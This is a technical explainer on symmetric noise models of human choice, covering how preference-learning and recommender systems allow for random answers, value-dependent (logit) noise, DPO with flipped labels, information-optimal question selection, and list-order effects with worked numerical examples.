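# Symmetric noise models of human choice: random answers, list order and learning from feedback

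## The model and its parameters

A symmetric noise model of choice is a simple account of why people's answers do not always match their preferences. Under the model, a person choosing among several options usually picks the one they prefer, but with some fixed probability picks one at random, with each option equally likely. Developers of recommender systems use versions of it to infer a user's tastes from a few answers, and people who train AI systems on human judgements use it to allow for mistakes.

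Suppose a recommender system shows a reader three papers, A, B and C, and the reader clicks on one. The intended choice is the paper they most want to read, which they would click on if they made no error. Suppose this is A. The system receives only the recorded answer, the click, which may be on B because the reader skimmed, misread a title or had stopped caring by that point in the session.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) uses the term "noiseless response model" for the assumption that every click is correct. Under this model, a click on A rules out all the preferences under which B or C would have been better. One mistaken click therefore permanently eliminates the reader's real preferences, however many correct answers follow. To avoid this, the system needs a probability for each possible answer given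 each possible intended choice. It can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a click supports each candidate set of preferences.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) represents each option as a list of features and each person as a list of weights. The intended choice is the option with the highest weighted sum of features. A noise channel, a term from communication theory, then turns the intended choice into the recorded answer, which may be a different option. The recorded answer provides information about the weights only through the intended choice.

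People may not always have an intended choice. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while choosing, and they treat the hidden utility function as a "methodological convenience". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that a restricted answer format can produce answers that don't reflect the person's state of mind. If a form has no "can't say" option, someone who cannot rank A against B will still click on something, and a noise model will count that click as right or wrong.

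### The symmetric channel

Write m for the number of options and α for reliability, the probability that the answer is the intended choice by intention and not by luck. With the remaining probability, 1 − α, the person picks uniformly at random among all m options, the intended one included. That gives the symmetric noise channel:

P(answer = intended choice) = α + (1 − α)/m

P(answer = any given other option) = (1 − α)/m

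With three papers and α = 0.7, blind picks make up 0.3 of all answers, or 0.1 for each paper. The whole model then fits in a 3 × 3 matrix:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Intended B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Intended C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The model is called symmetric because every wrong answer has the same probability, whichever paper the reader intended. The 0.8 on the diagonal is the sum of 0.7 for deliberate picks and 0.1 for random picks that happen to be right, and an observer can't tell the two apart. If a learner starts with no idea which paper the reader prefers, a click on A makes A eight times as likely as B (0.8 against 0.1), but B and C both remain possible.

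Pallone and colleagues let α range from 0, which is pure guessing, to 1, which is no error. They exclude symmetric matrices in which each wrong option is more likely than the intended one, as when a person avoids their favourite on purpose, because they consider these too pessimistic a starting point for learning.

### Converting between α, λ and ε

Either of two other parameters can replace α. The random-answer rate, λ = 1 − α, is the probability that the person picks at random. The error rate, ε = λ(m − 1)/m, is the probability that the recorded answer is wrong. The difference between them, λ/m, is the probability that the person picks at random and is still right, so for a given λ it is largest when there are few options.

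| Options (m) | ε from λ | α from ε | ε when α = 0.9 (λ = 0.1) | ε when α = 0.7 (λ = 0.3) | α when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | λ/2 | 1 − 2ε | 5% | 15% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2λ/3 | 1 − 3ε/2 | 6.7% | 20% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 9λ/10 | 1 − 10ε/9 | 9% | 27% | 0.89 |

With two options, a random answer is right half the time, so if 10% of answers are random, 5% are wrong as a result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the best-known papers in the area, describes training simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. It assumes a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which produces 5% errors, not 10%.

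Papers use different conventions, sometimes with the same letter. Pallone and colleagues call α the "noise level", although a higher α means less noise. Viappiani and Boutilier use α for the probability of the right answer, including lucky guesses, so the matrix above has α = 0.7 in the first paper and α = 0.8 in the second.

The literature on training image classifiers with faulty labels has the same problem. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) distinguishes two definitions of symmetric noise at rate τ. Some researchers replace a fraction τ of labels with a different label, which makes τ an error rate. Others replace a fraction τ with a label drawn from all the classes, including the true one, which makes τ a random-answer rate. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey, calls these "symm-exc" and "symm-inc". With ten classes the difference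 is small, since "40% noise" means 40% wrong labels under the first definition and 36% under the second. With two options it means 40% or 20%, and α is 0.2 or 0.6 respectively. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the confusion by giving both rates and the formula relating them, which is the formula for ε above.

Economists also use the term "symmetric noise", but in a different sense. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), the noise is a random amount added to a value, and it is symmetric when overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally likely. A person with symmetric noise in this sense can still make far more errors on hard choices than on easy ones, which the symmetric channel does not allow.

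### Three assumptions

The main assumption in Pallone and colleagues' model is that, given the intended choice, the recorded answer is independent of the person's preferences and of all their earlier answers. The model also assumes that the off-diagonal entries are equal. Together, these assumptions amount to three distinct claims about people, each of which can be false while the others hold.

In this model, the error rate does not depend on how close the options are in value. A reader who finds A barely better than B picks wrongly just as often as one who loves A and finds the other options dull. This is hard to reconcile with the usual motivation for the model. Pallone and colleagues explain random answers by moments of indecision, especially when the person has no strong opinion on any of the options. This roughly implies that random answers are more common when the options are close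 in value, in which case λ is not constant. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) develops this idea for choices between two options. In its model, a person who would rather not decide, but has to, sometimes thinks again until they reach a definite answer and otherwise picks one of the two at random. Since the chance of being undecided varies from pair to pair, so does the rate of random answers. Christiano and colleagues give a reason that fits a constant rate better, which is that raters keep making some errors however large the difference between the two clips becomes. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

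Errors do not depend on position either. Blind picks spread evenly over the list, so the top paper is as likely to be picked this way as the bottom one. In a more general channel, the person draws from some fixed distribution with probability 1 − α. That distribution could favour the first item, for example, and the symmetric channel is the special case in which it is flat. A position effect is a change in how often people choose an option that is caused by its place in the list. Such an effect would break the symmetry even if λ were constant. Pallone and colleagues consider a flat distribution reasonable when there are few options.

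Finally, the model assumes that errors are independent from one question to the next, which makes repetition useful. If a reader with α = 0.7 answers the same three-paper question three times, the chance that all three answers are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the reader has misread the title of A and goes on misreading it, the chance is close to 20%, and asking again provides almost no new information. Tiredness would also break independence, because errors would cluster towards the end of a session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions fatigue among the things that may change a person's reliability. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses a value-dependent model rather than the symmetric channel, but it also treats answers to different questions as independent once the person's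 utility function is given.

### Value-dependent noise

The main alternative gives up the claim about closeness in value and keeps the other two. Under value-dependent noise, errors become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. The standard form is the logit model. If option x has value u(x), then

P(answer = x) = exp(γu(x)) / Σ exp(γu(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options y on offer and γ sets how sharply the person tells values apart. For two options the probability of a mistake is 1/(1 + exp(γd)), where d is the difference in value. The formula has many names: Luce or Luce–Shepard in psychology, Bradley–Terry when the options come in pairs, Boltzmann in machine learning. Kaufmann and colleagues derive it from a picture in which the person perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever looks highest; disturbances with a particular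 skewed distribution, the Gumbel, yield exactly this formula. They call the multiplier the rationality coefficient. Viappiani and Boutilier call it a temperature, although a higher γ makes their users more accurate, and in other papers the temperature divides the values and a higher one means more noise.

Viappiani and Boutilier calculate the mistake rate for a close pair, whose options differ by 1/γ, and for a lopsided pair, whose options differ by 5/γ. The table compares their logit figures with those for a symmetric channel with 10% random answers and for the model Christiano and colleagues used, in which the person follows the logit formula 90% of the time and guesses otherwise.

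| Model | Mistakes on the close pair | Mistakes on the lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric channel, λ = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Logit | 27% | 0.7% |
| Logit with 10% random answers | 29% | 5.6% |

The combined model behaves like the logit on hard questions and like the symmetric channel on easy ones. Under the pure logit, a mistake is almost impossible when one option is much better than the other, so a learner that sees one has to revise its estimates a great deal. The combined model keeps the probability of a mistake at 5% or more, so the learner can attribute the mistake to a random pick instead.

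The symmetric channel makes its strangest predictions when two options are nearly tied. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and C is far worse than both. The channel gives A 80% of the answers and B 10%. If B improves just enough to overtake A, the two shares swap. The logit gives A and B almost equal shares in both cases, which is surely closer to how people act.

Under the symmetric channel, B and C each get 10% of the answers even if the person likes B nearly as much as A and cannot stand C. A thousand answers to the same question would therefore reveal the person's favourite but nothing about how they rank the other options. In the classical random utility model that Komarova (2026) takes as a benchmark in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, people choose one option more often than another exactly when its value is higher, so the frequencies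 reveal the full ranking. The logit also has this property.

The symmetric channel also violates Luce's choice axiom, which requires that adding an option leave the relative popularity of the others unchanged. If a reader with α = 0.7 is offered only papers A and B and prefers A, A gets 85% of the answers and B gets 15%. If a third paper is added that they like better than both, A and B drop to 10% each, so A loses its lead of nearly six to one. Under the logit, the ratio would not change. Viappiani and Boutilier list the axiom among reasonable requirements on a response model but note that it is disputed, which weakens this objection.

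### Reward models and DPO

Two methods of training AI systems on human comparisons rely on the logit formula. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs. It is trained so that the logit formula, applied to its scores, predicts which of two outputs people preferred. Further training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but replaces each answer's score with the language model's probability for that answer relative to the probability under a fixed reference model.

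Researchers who study faulty comparisons usually call the errors flips, since with two options the only possible error is to record the pair the wrong way round. The flip rate ε equals λ/2. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) restricts ε to values below one half, which is the same as requiring α to be above zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes a corrected form of DPO whose training loss has 1 − 2ε, which equals α, in the denominator. The overview puts most real annotation noise at flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2. On the symmetric model, α would then lie between 0.9 and 0.6, and between 10% and 40% of answers would be blind picks.

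Using a single flip rate for a whole dataset keeps the assumption that errors do not depend on how close the options are in value, and some recent work drops it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each comparison from features such as the gap between the two responses' estimated rewards and the length of the responses, on the ground that long texts tire the annotator. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) corrupts its training labels in two ways, one that flips them uniformly and one that flips near-ties more often than clear cases, and describes the second as more realistic.

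## Theory of learning: what one noisy answer can teach

With the symmetric channel, a system can calculate how much to update its beliefs after a single click and which options to offer next. Pallone and colleagues prove the main results for questions with any number of options.

The symbol θ stands for the person's list of weights. In a catalogue of papers, one weight might measure interest in theory and another might measure interest in experiments. θ is unknown at first, so the system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values.

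A question that offers m papers divides the possible values of θ into m regions, where region i contains every θ for which paper i is the intended choice. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the intended choice, so each region is a cone from the origin, and the system can learn the proportions between the weights but not their overall size. Two readers with the same tastes, one strong and one mild, produce the same pattern of answers. Under the logit model their patterns would differ, because the reader with stronger tastes would make fewer mistakes.

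### The Bayesian update

Write q(z) for the probability, before the answer, that θ lies in region z. This is also the probability that option z is the intended choice. When the person picks option y, Bayes' rule gives

new q(z) = q(z) × P(answer y given intended choice z) / P(answer y)

Under the symmetric channel, the denominator is αq(y) + (1 − α)/m. Suppose a reader with α = 0.7 sees three papers, to which the system initially assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and picks the second.

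| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the answer "option 2" if this is the intended choice | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the answer (product divided by 0.31) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Option 1 keeps a probability of about one in six, so the system can recover if the click was a mistake. If the reader sees the same question again and picks option 1, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03. The two conflicting answers cancel, and options 1 and 2 return to their original ratio of five to three. Option 3 becomes less likely because neither answer supported it.

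The update multiplies the probability of every θ in region 2 by about 2.6 and of every θ elsewhere by about 0.32. The answer therefore shifts probability between regions but doesn't change the relative odds of two values of θ in the same region.

### Measuring what the system learns

Pallone and colleagues measure the system's uncertainty by its entropy. For a list of probabilities, the entropy in bits is

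h(q) = −Σ q(z) log2 q(z)

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log2 m, when all m options are equally likely. In the example, the entropy of the intended choice falls from 1.49 bits to 0.97. The information in a question is the expected fall in entropy over the answers the system might get. A single answer can still increase the entropy. If the system had given option 1 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the answer "option 2" would have left options 1 and 2 each with a probability of 0.47 and raised the entropy from 0.92 bits to 1.26.

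Since θ varies continuously, we measure its uncertainty with differential entropy, which replaces the sum used for discrete quantities with an integral. In *Twenty Questions with Noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) compare losing one bit of entropy to halving the length of an interval in which the unknown quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere.

The central identity in Pallone and colleagues' analysis is that an answer carries exactly as much information about θ as about the intended choice. They assume that θ affects the recorded answer only through the intended choice, and each intended choice corresponds to one region of θ values. The answer therefore gives information only about which region θ is in.

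They also show that the cost of noise separates out:

uncertainty about θ after the recorded answer = uncertainty about θ after learning the intended choice + uncertainty about the intended choice after the recorded answer

In the three-paper example, learning the reader's intended choice would provide 1.49 bits of information. A recorded answer leaves an average of 0.87 bits of uncertainty about that choice, so the question provides 0.61 bits.

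This identity fails when noise depends on value. Under the logit model, a person whose θ lies deep inside region 1 picks option 1 more reliably than a person whose θ lies near its edge, so the answer carries some information about where in the region θ lies. A system that applies the symmetric channel to such a person discards that information.

### Channel capacity

The expected information in a question has a simple formula. If q is the list of probabilities for the intended choice, the probability of each recorded answer y is αq(y) + (1 − α)/m, and

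information = entropy of the recorded answer − h

where h is the entropy of one row of the channel matrix. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the system. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the system knew the intended choice, and this part is pure noise.

In a symmetric channel every row contains the same numbers in a different order, so h is the same for every question. The system can only increase the first term. This term reaches its maximum, log2 m, when all the answers are equally likely, which happens when all the intended choices are equally likely. The maximum information, or channel capacity, is therefore

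C = log2 m − h

For three options and α = 0.7, the row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), h is 0.92 bits and C is 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits. The table also gives the results for two and ten options, and a cruder upper limit of α log2 m that Pallone and colleagues derive.

| Options (m) | Information without noise, log2 m | Crude bound, α log2 m | Entropy of a row, h | Capacity, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
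| 3 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.33 | 1.70 | 1.62 |

When 70% of answers are deliberate, the crude bound is 70% of the information. Reaching it would require the system to identify the deliberate answers, so that it could rely on them completely and discard the rest. In practice it has to discount every answer equally. With two options this loses 0.31 bits, and the real capacity is little more than half of the bound. Whether an answer was random is a yes-or-no fact with an entropy of 0.88 bits when α = 0.7, so the loss from not knowing it can never exceed 0.88 bits, however many options there are.

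A "can't say" button would close the gap if people pressed it exactly when they would otherwise have picked at random. With two options, this gives an erasure channel, whose capacity Jedynak and colleagues list as one minus the probability of erasure, or 0.70 bits when λ = 0.3. The button would raise the capacity per question by about 80%. It would not help when a reader misreads a title without realizing it.

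Small differences in capacity add up over several questions. Ten ideal questions with three options give 6.6 bits at α = 0.7, enough to shrink the range of plausible preferences by a factor of about 100. Without noise, the factor would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

### Choosing the options to offer

The formula implies that a question should offer options that the system believes the person is equally likely to prefer. If the system can already predict the answer, asking adds little information. At α = 0.7, a three-paper question gives only 0.19 bits, less than a third of the capacity, if the system is already 90% sure of the intended choice and splits the remaining 10% evenly between the other two papers.

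The rule depends on symmetry. Suppose that a person who means "no" always answers "no", but one who means "yes" answers "no" half the time. By the formulas that Jedynak and colleagues give for this "Z channel", the best question has a 0.4 probability that the true answer is "yes", and it yields 0.32 bits. A question with even odds yields 0.31 bits, so a system that wrongly assumed symmetry would lose only about 0.01 bits per question in this case.

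Real catalogues seldom contain a perfectly balanced question. Pallone and colleagues therefore bound the loss from an imperfect one. Let D be the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities q(z) and 1/m. Then the shortfall from capacity lies between

(log2 e) α² D / (2(α + (1 − α)/m)) and (log2 e) α² D / (2(1 − α)/m)

where log2 e is about 1.44. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is 0.047, and at α = 0.7 the bounds are 0.02 and 0.16 bits. The actual shortfall is 0.05 bits, so this rather lopsided question still achieves 93% of capacity. Because both bounds are quadratic, halving every difference divides them by four. A system with a large catalogue can afford to search only a sample of the possible questions and take the most balanced one it finds.

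A perfectly balanced question would always exist if the system could invent papers with any features. With two papers, the boundary between the regions is a flat surface through the origin. Suppose the first paper has probability p of being the intended choice. The system can rotate the boundary by gradually changing the papers' features until the two sides swap and the first paper's probability is 1 − p. The probability changes smoothly along the way, so at some point it equals one half. For more than two papers, Pallone and colleagues divide a plane into wedges of equal probability, construct papers whose boundaries match the wedges, and extend the result to any number of features.

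The argument needs a prior that spreads smoothly over the possible values of θ. Jedynak and colleagues make the same assumption about their target and warn that their proofs do not carry over easily to a discrete target. If the prior covered only five equally likely kinds of reader, no two-option question could split them evenly.

When the channel is not symmetric, there may be no ideal question, even if papers can be invented. For example, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. Any two-paper question then has even odds, which makes every opening pair ideal under the symmetric channel but none ideal under a channel where the best odds are two to one.

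The equal-probability rule is in tension with the assumption of constant noise. As the system narrows down θ, the questions whose answers it can predict least well are increasingly those where the person sees little difference between the options, and people plausibly make the most mistakes on these questions. Jedynak and colleagues point to a related problem, stochastic root-finding, in which a searcher looks for the point where a function crosses zero and noise usually increases near the crossing. Their model excludes this because the noise in an answer depends only on the true answer. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* describes such constant noise as typical of the literature. If λ rises near ties, a system that follows the rule will learn more slowly than the theory predicts, and it will be overconfident because it assumes too little noise on the questions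 it asks.

### Asking several questions

Choosing the most informative question at each step is a greedy policy, because it ignores later questions. Pallone and colleagues call their version "entropy pursuit". Greedy policies often do badly in planning problems, where a worse choice now can lead to a better result later. Under the symmetric channel, this trade-off does not arise as long as the system can always construct a balanced question.

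The proof is short. The total information from a series of answers is the sum of the information each adds, given the answers before it. No single answer can add more than C on average, whatever has come before, so K questions can add at most K × C. A system that asks a balanced question every time reaches this limit. Asking a less informative question now cannot improve the total, because no later question can add more than C on average.

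Jedynak and colleagues had proved the same result for yes-or-no questions by working backwards. With one question left, the best policy is to ask the most informative question, which reduces entropy by C. With two left, the last question will reduce entropy by C whatever the first question and its answer, so the first can be chosen as if it were the only one. The same reasoning applies to any number of questions. They also show that if the system may ask about any collection of intervals, a series of questions fixed in advance reduces entropy as fast on average as one that adapts to the answers.

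The proviso about balanced questions matters. *Finding optimal measurement sequences for broken or constrained measuring devices* (Loxley, 2026) gives an example without noise. An instrument can take up to two measurements to locate a number between 0 and 1. Each measurement reveals whether the number is to the left or right of a chosen point, but the instrument breaks after its first "left". The greedy policy measures first at 1/2, which gives 1 bit and a 50% chance of a second measurement worth another bit, for an expected total of 1.5 bits. The best policy measures first at 1/3, which gives only 0.92 bits but a 2/3 chance of the second measurement, for an expected total of 1.58 bits.

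The gap widens with more measurements. If the instrument can never subdivide an interval to the left of a measured point, the greedy policy yields at most 2 bits in total, while the best policy yields log2(N + 1) bits from N measurements, or 4 bits from 15 measurements.

A recommender system's catalogue may impose a milder version of the same constraint. The remaining papers might be able to split the plausible preferences evenly after one answer but not after another. In that case, the system might do better to ask a slightly unbalanced question first. The theorem does not cover this case, although simulations by Pallone and colleagues suggest that a large catalogue comes reasonably close to the ideal.

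Greedy information-seeking goes back to the 1950s, when Dennis Lindley proposed that researchers perform the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces this history and notes that people often overlook the rule's failures. For noisy tests, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) proposes a different greedy criterion and proves that its expected cost is competitive with the best possible policy's. Its applications include designing experiments to distinguish theories of how people decide under uncertainty.

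### Noisy twenty questions and binary search

Pallone and colleagues' problem descends from the game of twenty questions. In 1961, Alfréd Rényi studied a version in which a given percentage of the answers are wrong. Two years later, Horstein analysed a communication problem with the same structure. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) summarises his analysis. A sender wants to convey a number through a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability, and can see what the receiver gets. At each step, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution. In preference learning, the user is the sender and the system is the receiver. Both answers are equally likely at the median, so Horstein's scheme already follows the equal-probability rule.

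Jedynak and colleagues credit Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) with showing that the error probability of a similar scheme falls at an asymptotically optimal rate. They add that Karp and Kleinberg later studied noisy binary search in a larger analysis that allows the error rate to vary. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) extends the game to several respondents. It includes a model of human error and covers a case in which the error rates are unknown.

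Binary search depends on an ordering, since each answer rules out everything above or below a point. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, dropped this requirement. He assumes N hypotheses, each predicting yes or no for every possible question, and the system asks the question that splits them most evenly. An even split may not exist, but Nowak shows that a nearly even one usually does if the system can move from any question to any other in small steps, with only one hypothesis changing its prediction at each step. The balance between yes and no then shifts gradually and has to pass close to the middle. Hypotheses defined by flat boundaries, as in Pallone and colleagues' two-option questions, satisfy this condition if the system can ask about any point in the space.

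A system can handle noise by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer, but Nowak shows that this is wasteful and analyses a method that reweights hypotheses after each answer, much like the Bayesian update above. Finding one threshold among 1,000 takes ten questions without noise. With a 15% flip rate (α = 0.7) and a target of 95% confidence, Nowak's guarantee for repetition requires asking each one 44 times, or 440 questions in total, while the guarantee for reweighting requires 139. Both figures are pessimistic because they come from worst-case bounds. At 0.39 bits per answer, any method needs at least about 24 questions.

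The guarantee for Nowak's method holds only if the assumed error rate is higher than the true one. The figure of 139 comes from assuming about 30% errors when the true rate is 15%. This gap is partly an artefact of the proof, because exact Bayesian updating uses the true rate. But it makes sense to err on the high side, because a system that assumes too little noise overreacts to each mistake, while one that assumes too much only learns more slowly.

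Nowak also considers what happens if none of the hypotheses is correct, as when a reader's tastes don't fit any list of weights. The adaptive method may then choose unhelpful questions and settle on a poor answer. As a safeguard, he has the system choose one third of the questions adaptively and another third at random, and fit a hypothesis to each set. It uses the last third for questions where the two hypotheses disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. With n questions, the expected error is at most √(3/n) above that of the better hypothesis, or 0.1 for 300 questions. Pallone and colleagues offer no comparable safeguard.

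A separate line of research replaces random errors with deliberate ones. In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) consider an opponent who may lie at most k times. Identifying one of a million equally likely possibilities takes about 20 questions if the opponent is honest, and each permitted lie adds roughly 4.3 more. This approach does not assume that errors are independent, so it could accommodate a reader who repeatedly misreads the same title. However, it limits the total number of errors in advance, whereas under the symmetric channel the expected number grows with every question.

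### From information to correct predictions

A recommender system ultimately needs to predict what people will prefer, and entropy measures this only indirectly. Pallone and colleagues therefore consider a test in which the system, after k questions, has to name the person's intended choice among n randomly selected options. Using Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error, they show that

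probability of a wrong prediction ≥ (H − kC − 1) / log2 n

where H is the average entropy of the test answer before the system has asked anything.

If a test has ten options, all equally likely at first, and a system asks three-option questions at α = 0.7, the system will on average fail the test at least 50% of the time after one question, 30% after two and 10% after three. From the fourth question onwards, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For a test with only two options, H is at most one bit, so the bound is never positive. It is therefore uninformative for the simulations by Pallone and colleagues, which use two-option tests.

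The bound shows that a system cannot predict well without reducing its uncertainty about θ, but it does not show that reducing this uncertainty is enough. A system might learn a great deal about how a reader weighs two obscure topics and still be unable to predict their choices among ordinary papers. Pallone and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not account for this kind of redundancy, and they also study a policy that aims directly at correct predictions. That policy needs far more computation because the system has to compare each candidate question with each possible test question.

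### Do more options help?

According to the capacity formula, more options are always better. At α = 0.7, the answer to a ten-option question can give four times as much information as the answer to a two-option question. On this basis, a system should show the longest list that fits on the screen.

The calculation assumes that α is the same for a list of ten as for a pair, which is hard to believe. Comparing ten papers takes more effort than comparing two, and a reader who loses patience will click on any of them. If α falls to about 0.42 with ten options, the answer carries no more information than a choice among three at α = 0.7. Similarly, a choice among three carries less information than a choice between two at α = 0.7 if α for the three is below 0.54.

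At the threshold of α = 0.42, 52% of choices from a list of ten are wrong, compared with 20% of choices from a list of three at α = 0.7. The choices from ten can still be equally informative, because a correct answer out of ten rules out much more. Reliability would have to fall severely before long lists became less informative per question.

But questions with more options also take longer to answer. If the time is proportional to the number of papers the reader has to consider, we should compare capacity divided by m. Even if α stays at 0.7 throughout, this is 0.20 bits per paper for two options, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for ten. Three options are best by this measure, with four almost as good, and the case for short lists is stronger if α falls as lists get longer.

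Pallone and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. They expect the channel to get worse as m grows, and mention "decision paralysis" as the extreme case, in which the answers no longer contain useful information. They therefore advise against using entropy to choose the number of options, because maximising entropy with α held fixed always leads to more options. A designer would need to measure α separately for each list length.

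## Theory of order: when position can be ignored

The symmetric channel spreads blind picks evenly over the list. Pallone and colleagues consider this reasonable only for small sets, where "the ordering should not matter". In a long list, they write, an option's place might affect the response. They do not say how small a set must be, and they do not test whether order doesn't matter in small sets, since their simulations use symmetric noise throughout. Only experiments can show whether people ignore order in short lists, but theory can show what goes wrong if they don't and which position effects a designer can remove by shuffling the list.

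### Blind picks that favour the top

In the more general channel that Pallone and colleagues describe, blind picks follow a fixed distribution v, which need not be flat. If v gives a probability to each place in the list, then

P(answer = option in place j, if it is the intended choice) = α + (1 − α)v_j

P(answer = option in place j, if it is not) = (1 − α)v_j

In practice v might favour either end of the list. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) mentions a primacy effect, in which people favour the first few options because they examine them more attentively, and a recency effect, in which people favour the last few because they remember them more vividly.

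If there are two papers, with α = 0.8 and v = (0.75, 0.25), then three quarters of blind picks land on the top paper and the channel is as follows.

| | Click on top paper | Click on bottom paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intended paper is on top | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Intended paper is at the bottom | 0.15 | 0.85 |

These numbers, and the ones that follow from them, come from the model, not from measurements. Suppose a site always lists A above B, and half of its readers prefer each. A gets 95% of the clicks from readers who prefer it and 15% from readers who prefer B, so a true 50:50 split looks like 55:45. Collecting more clicks only makes the site more certain of the wrong figure. A would appear to have majority support whenever more than about 44% of readers preferred it.

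A site that knows α and v can undo the bias. If p is the true share of readers who prefer A, then A's share of the clicks is 0.15 + 0.8p, and the site can solve for p. Pallone and colleagues show that a channel of this type is invertible whenever α is above zero, so different true shares always produce different click shares. But a site that wrongly assumes the symmetric channel will subtract 0.10 instead of 0.15 and arrive at 56:44, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected click shares.

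The bias does less harm if the aim is to find one reader's favourite by asking the same question many times. A reader who prefers the bottom paper still clicks on it 85% of the time. If α is above one half, the intended option gets the most clicks wherever it is in the list, because there are too few blind picks to outnumber the deliberate ones. However, a system that assumes the symmetric channel will still give each click the wrong weight. A click on the top paper should multiply the odds in its favour by about 6 (0.95/0.15), and a click on the bottom paper by 17 (0.85/0.05). The symmetric channel with the same α multiplies them by 9 in both cases.

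### Shuffling the list

If the site instead puts the two papers in a random order for each reader, the intended paper is on top half the time. The probability of a correct click is then (0.95 + 0.85)/2, or 0.90, whichever paper the reader intends. This is the symmetric channel with α = 0.8, so a 50:50 split in what readers intend now produces, on average, a 50:50 split in clicks.

The same holds for any number of options m. A random order puts the intended option in each place with probability 1/m. Since the entries of v add up to one, the average probability of a correct answer is α + (1 − α)/m, and the average probability of choosing each other option is (1 − α)/m. Neither depends on the distribution v, so the designer doesn't need to know it.

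The argument also applies to mistakes other than blind picks, such as when a reader's finger slips onto the next paper down or they read the bottom of the list carelessly. If the mistakes depend only on position, a random order is equally likely to put any of the wrong options where the mistake lands. Wrong answers therefore spread evenly over the wrong options, and α depends on the average accuracy across positions.

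Rotating the list is not always enough. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each paper in each place once, which cancels v. But B comes directly after A in two of these orders and C never does, so every slip from A to the next paper lands on B. Using all six possible orders solves this.

The designer should also shuffle again before repeating a question. With a fresh order each time, the chance that the reader gets the two-paper question wrong three times in a row is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the site shuffles only once, the chance is the average of 0.05³ and 0.15³, or about 0.18%. The errors are then no longer independent across repetitions, because a reader whose preferred paper landed at the bottom has the higher error rate every time.

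Shuffling removes the bias, but a system that then ignores where each paper stood discards some information. If both papers are equally likely beforehand to be the intended choice, the clicked paper has an 86% chance of being the intended one if it was at the top and 94% if it was at the bottom. A system that treats all clicks alike uses 90% for both. A click provides about 0.545 bits if the system records the position and knows v, and 0.531 bits otherwise. If every blind pick went to the top paper, a click on the bottom one would be conclusive, and recording the position would raise the information per click from 0.53 to 0.61 bits.

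The record also helps detect a position effect. If the order is random, an unbiased reader clicks on the top paper half the time in the long run. In this example the top paper gets 55% of the clicks.

### Readers who take the first acceptable option

Shuffling does not restore the symmetric channel when errors depend on an option's place and its value together. For example, in a list of three papers, A is the best, B is acceptable and C is not. One reader goes down the list and clicks on the first acceptable paper. Another looks at all three, values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 2, and adds 3 to whichever is on top.

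| Order | Reader who takes the first acceptable paper | Reader who adds 3 to the top paper |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| A, C, B | A | A |
| B, A, C | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |
| Share of clicks (A, B, C) | 50%, 50%, 0% | 67%, 33%, 0% |

Both readers make mistakes, and they always choose B when they do. A symmetric channel that is correct half the time would output B and C 25% of the time each.

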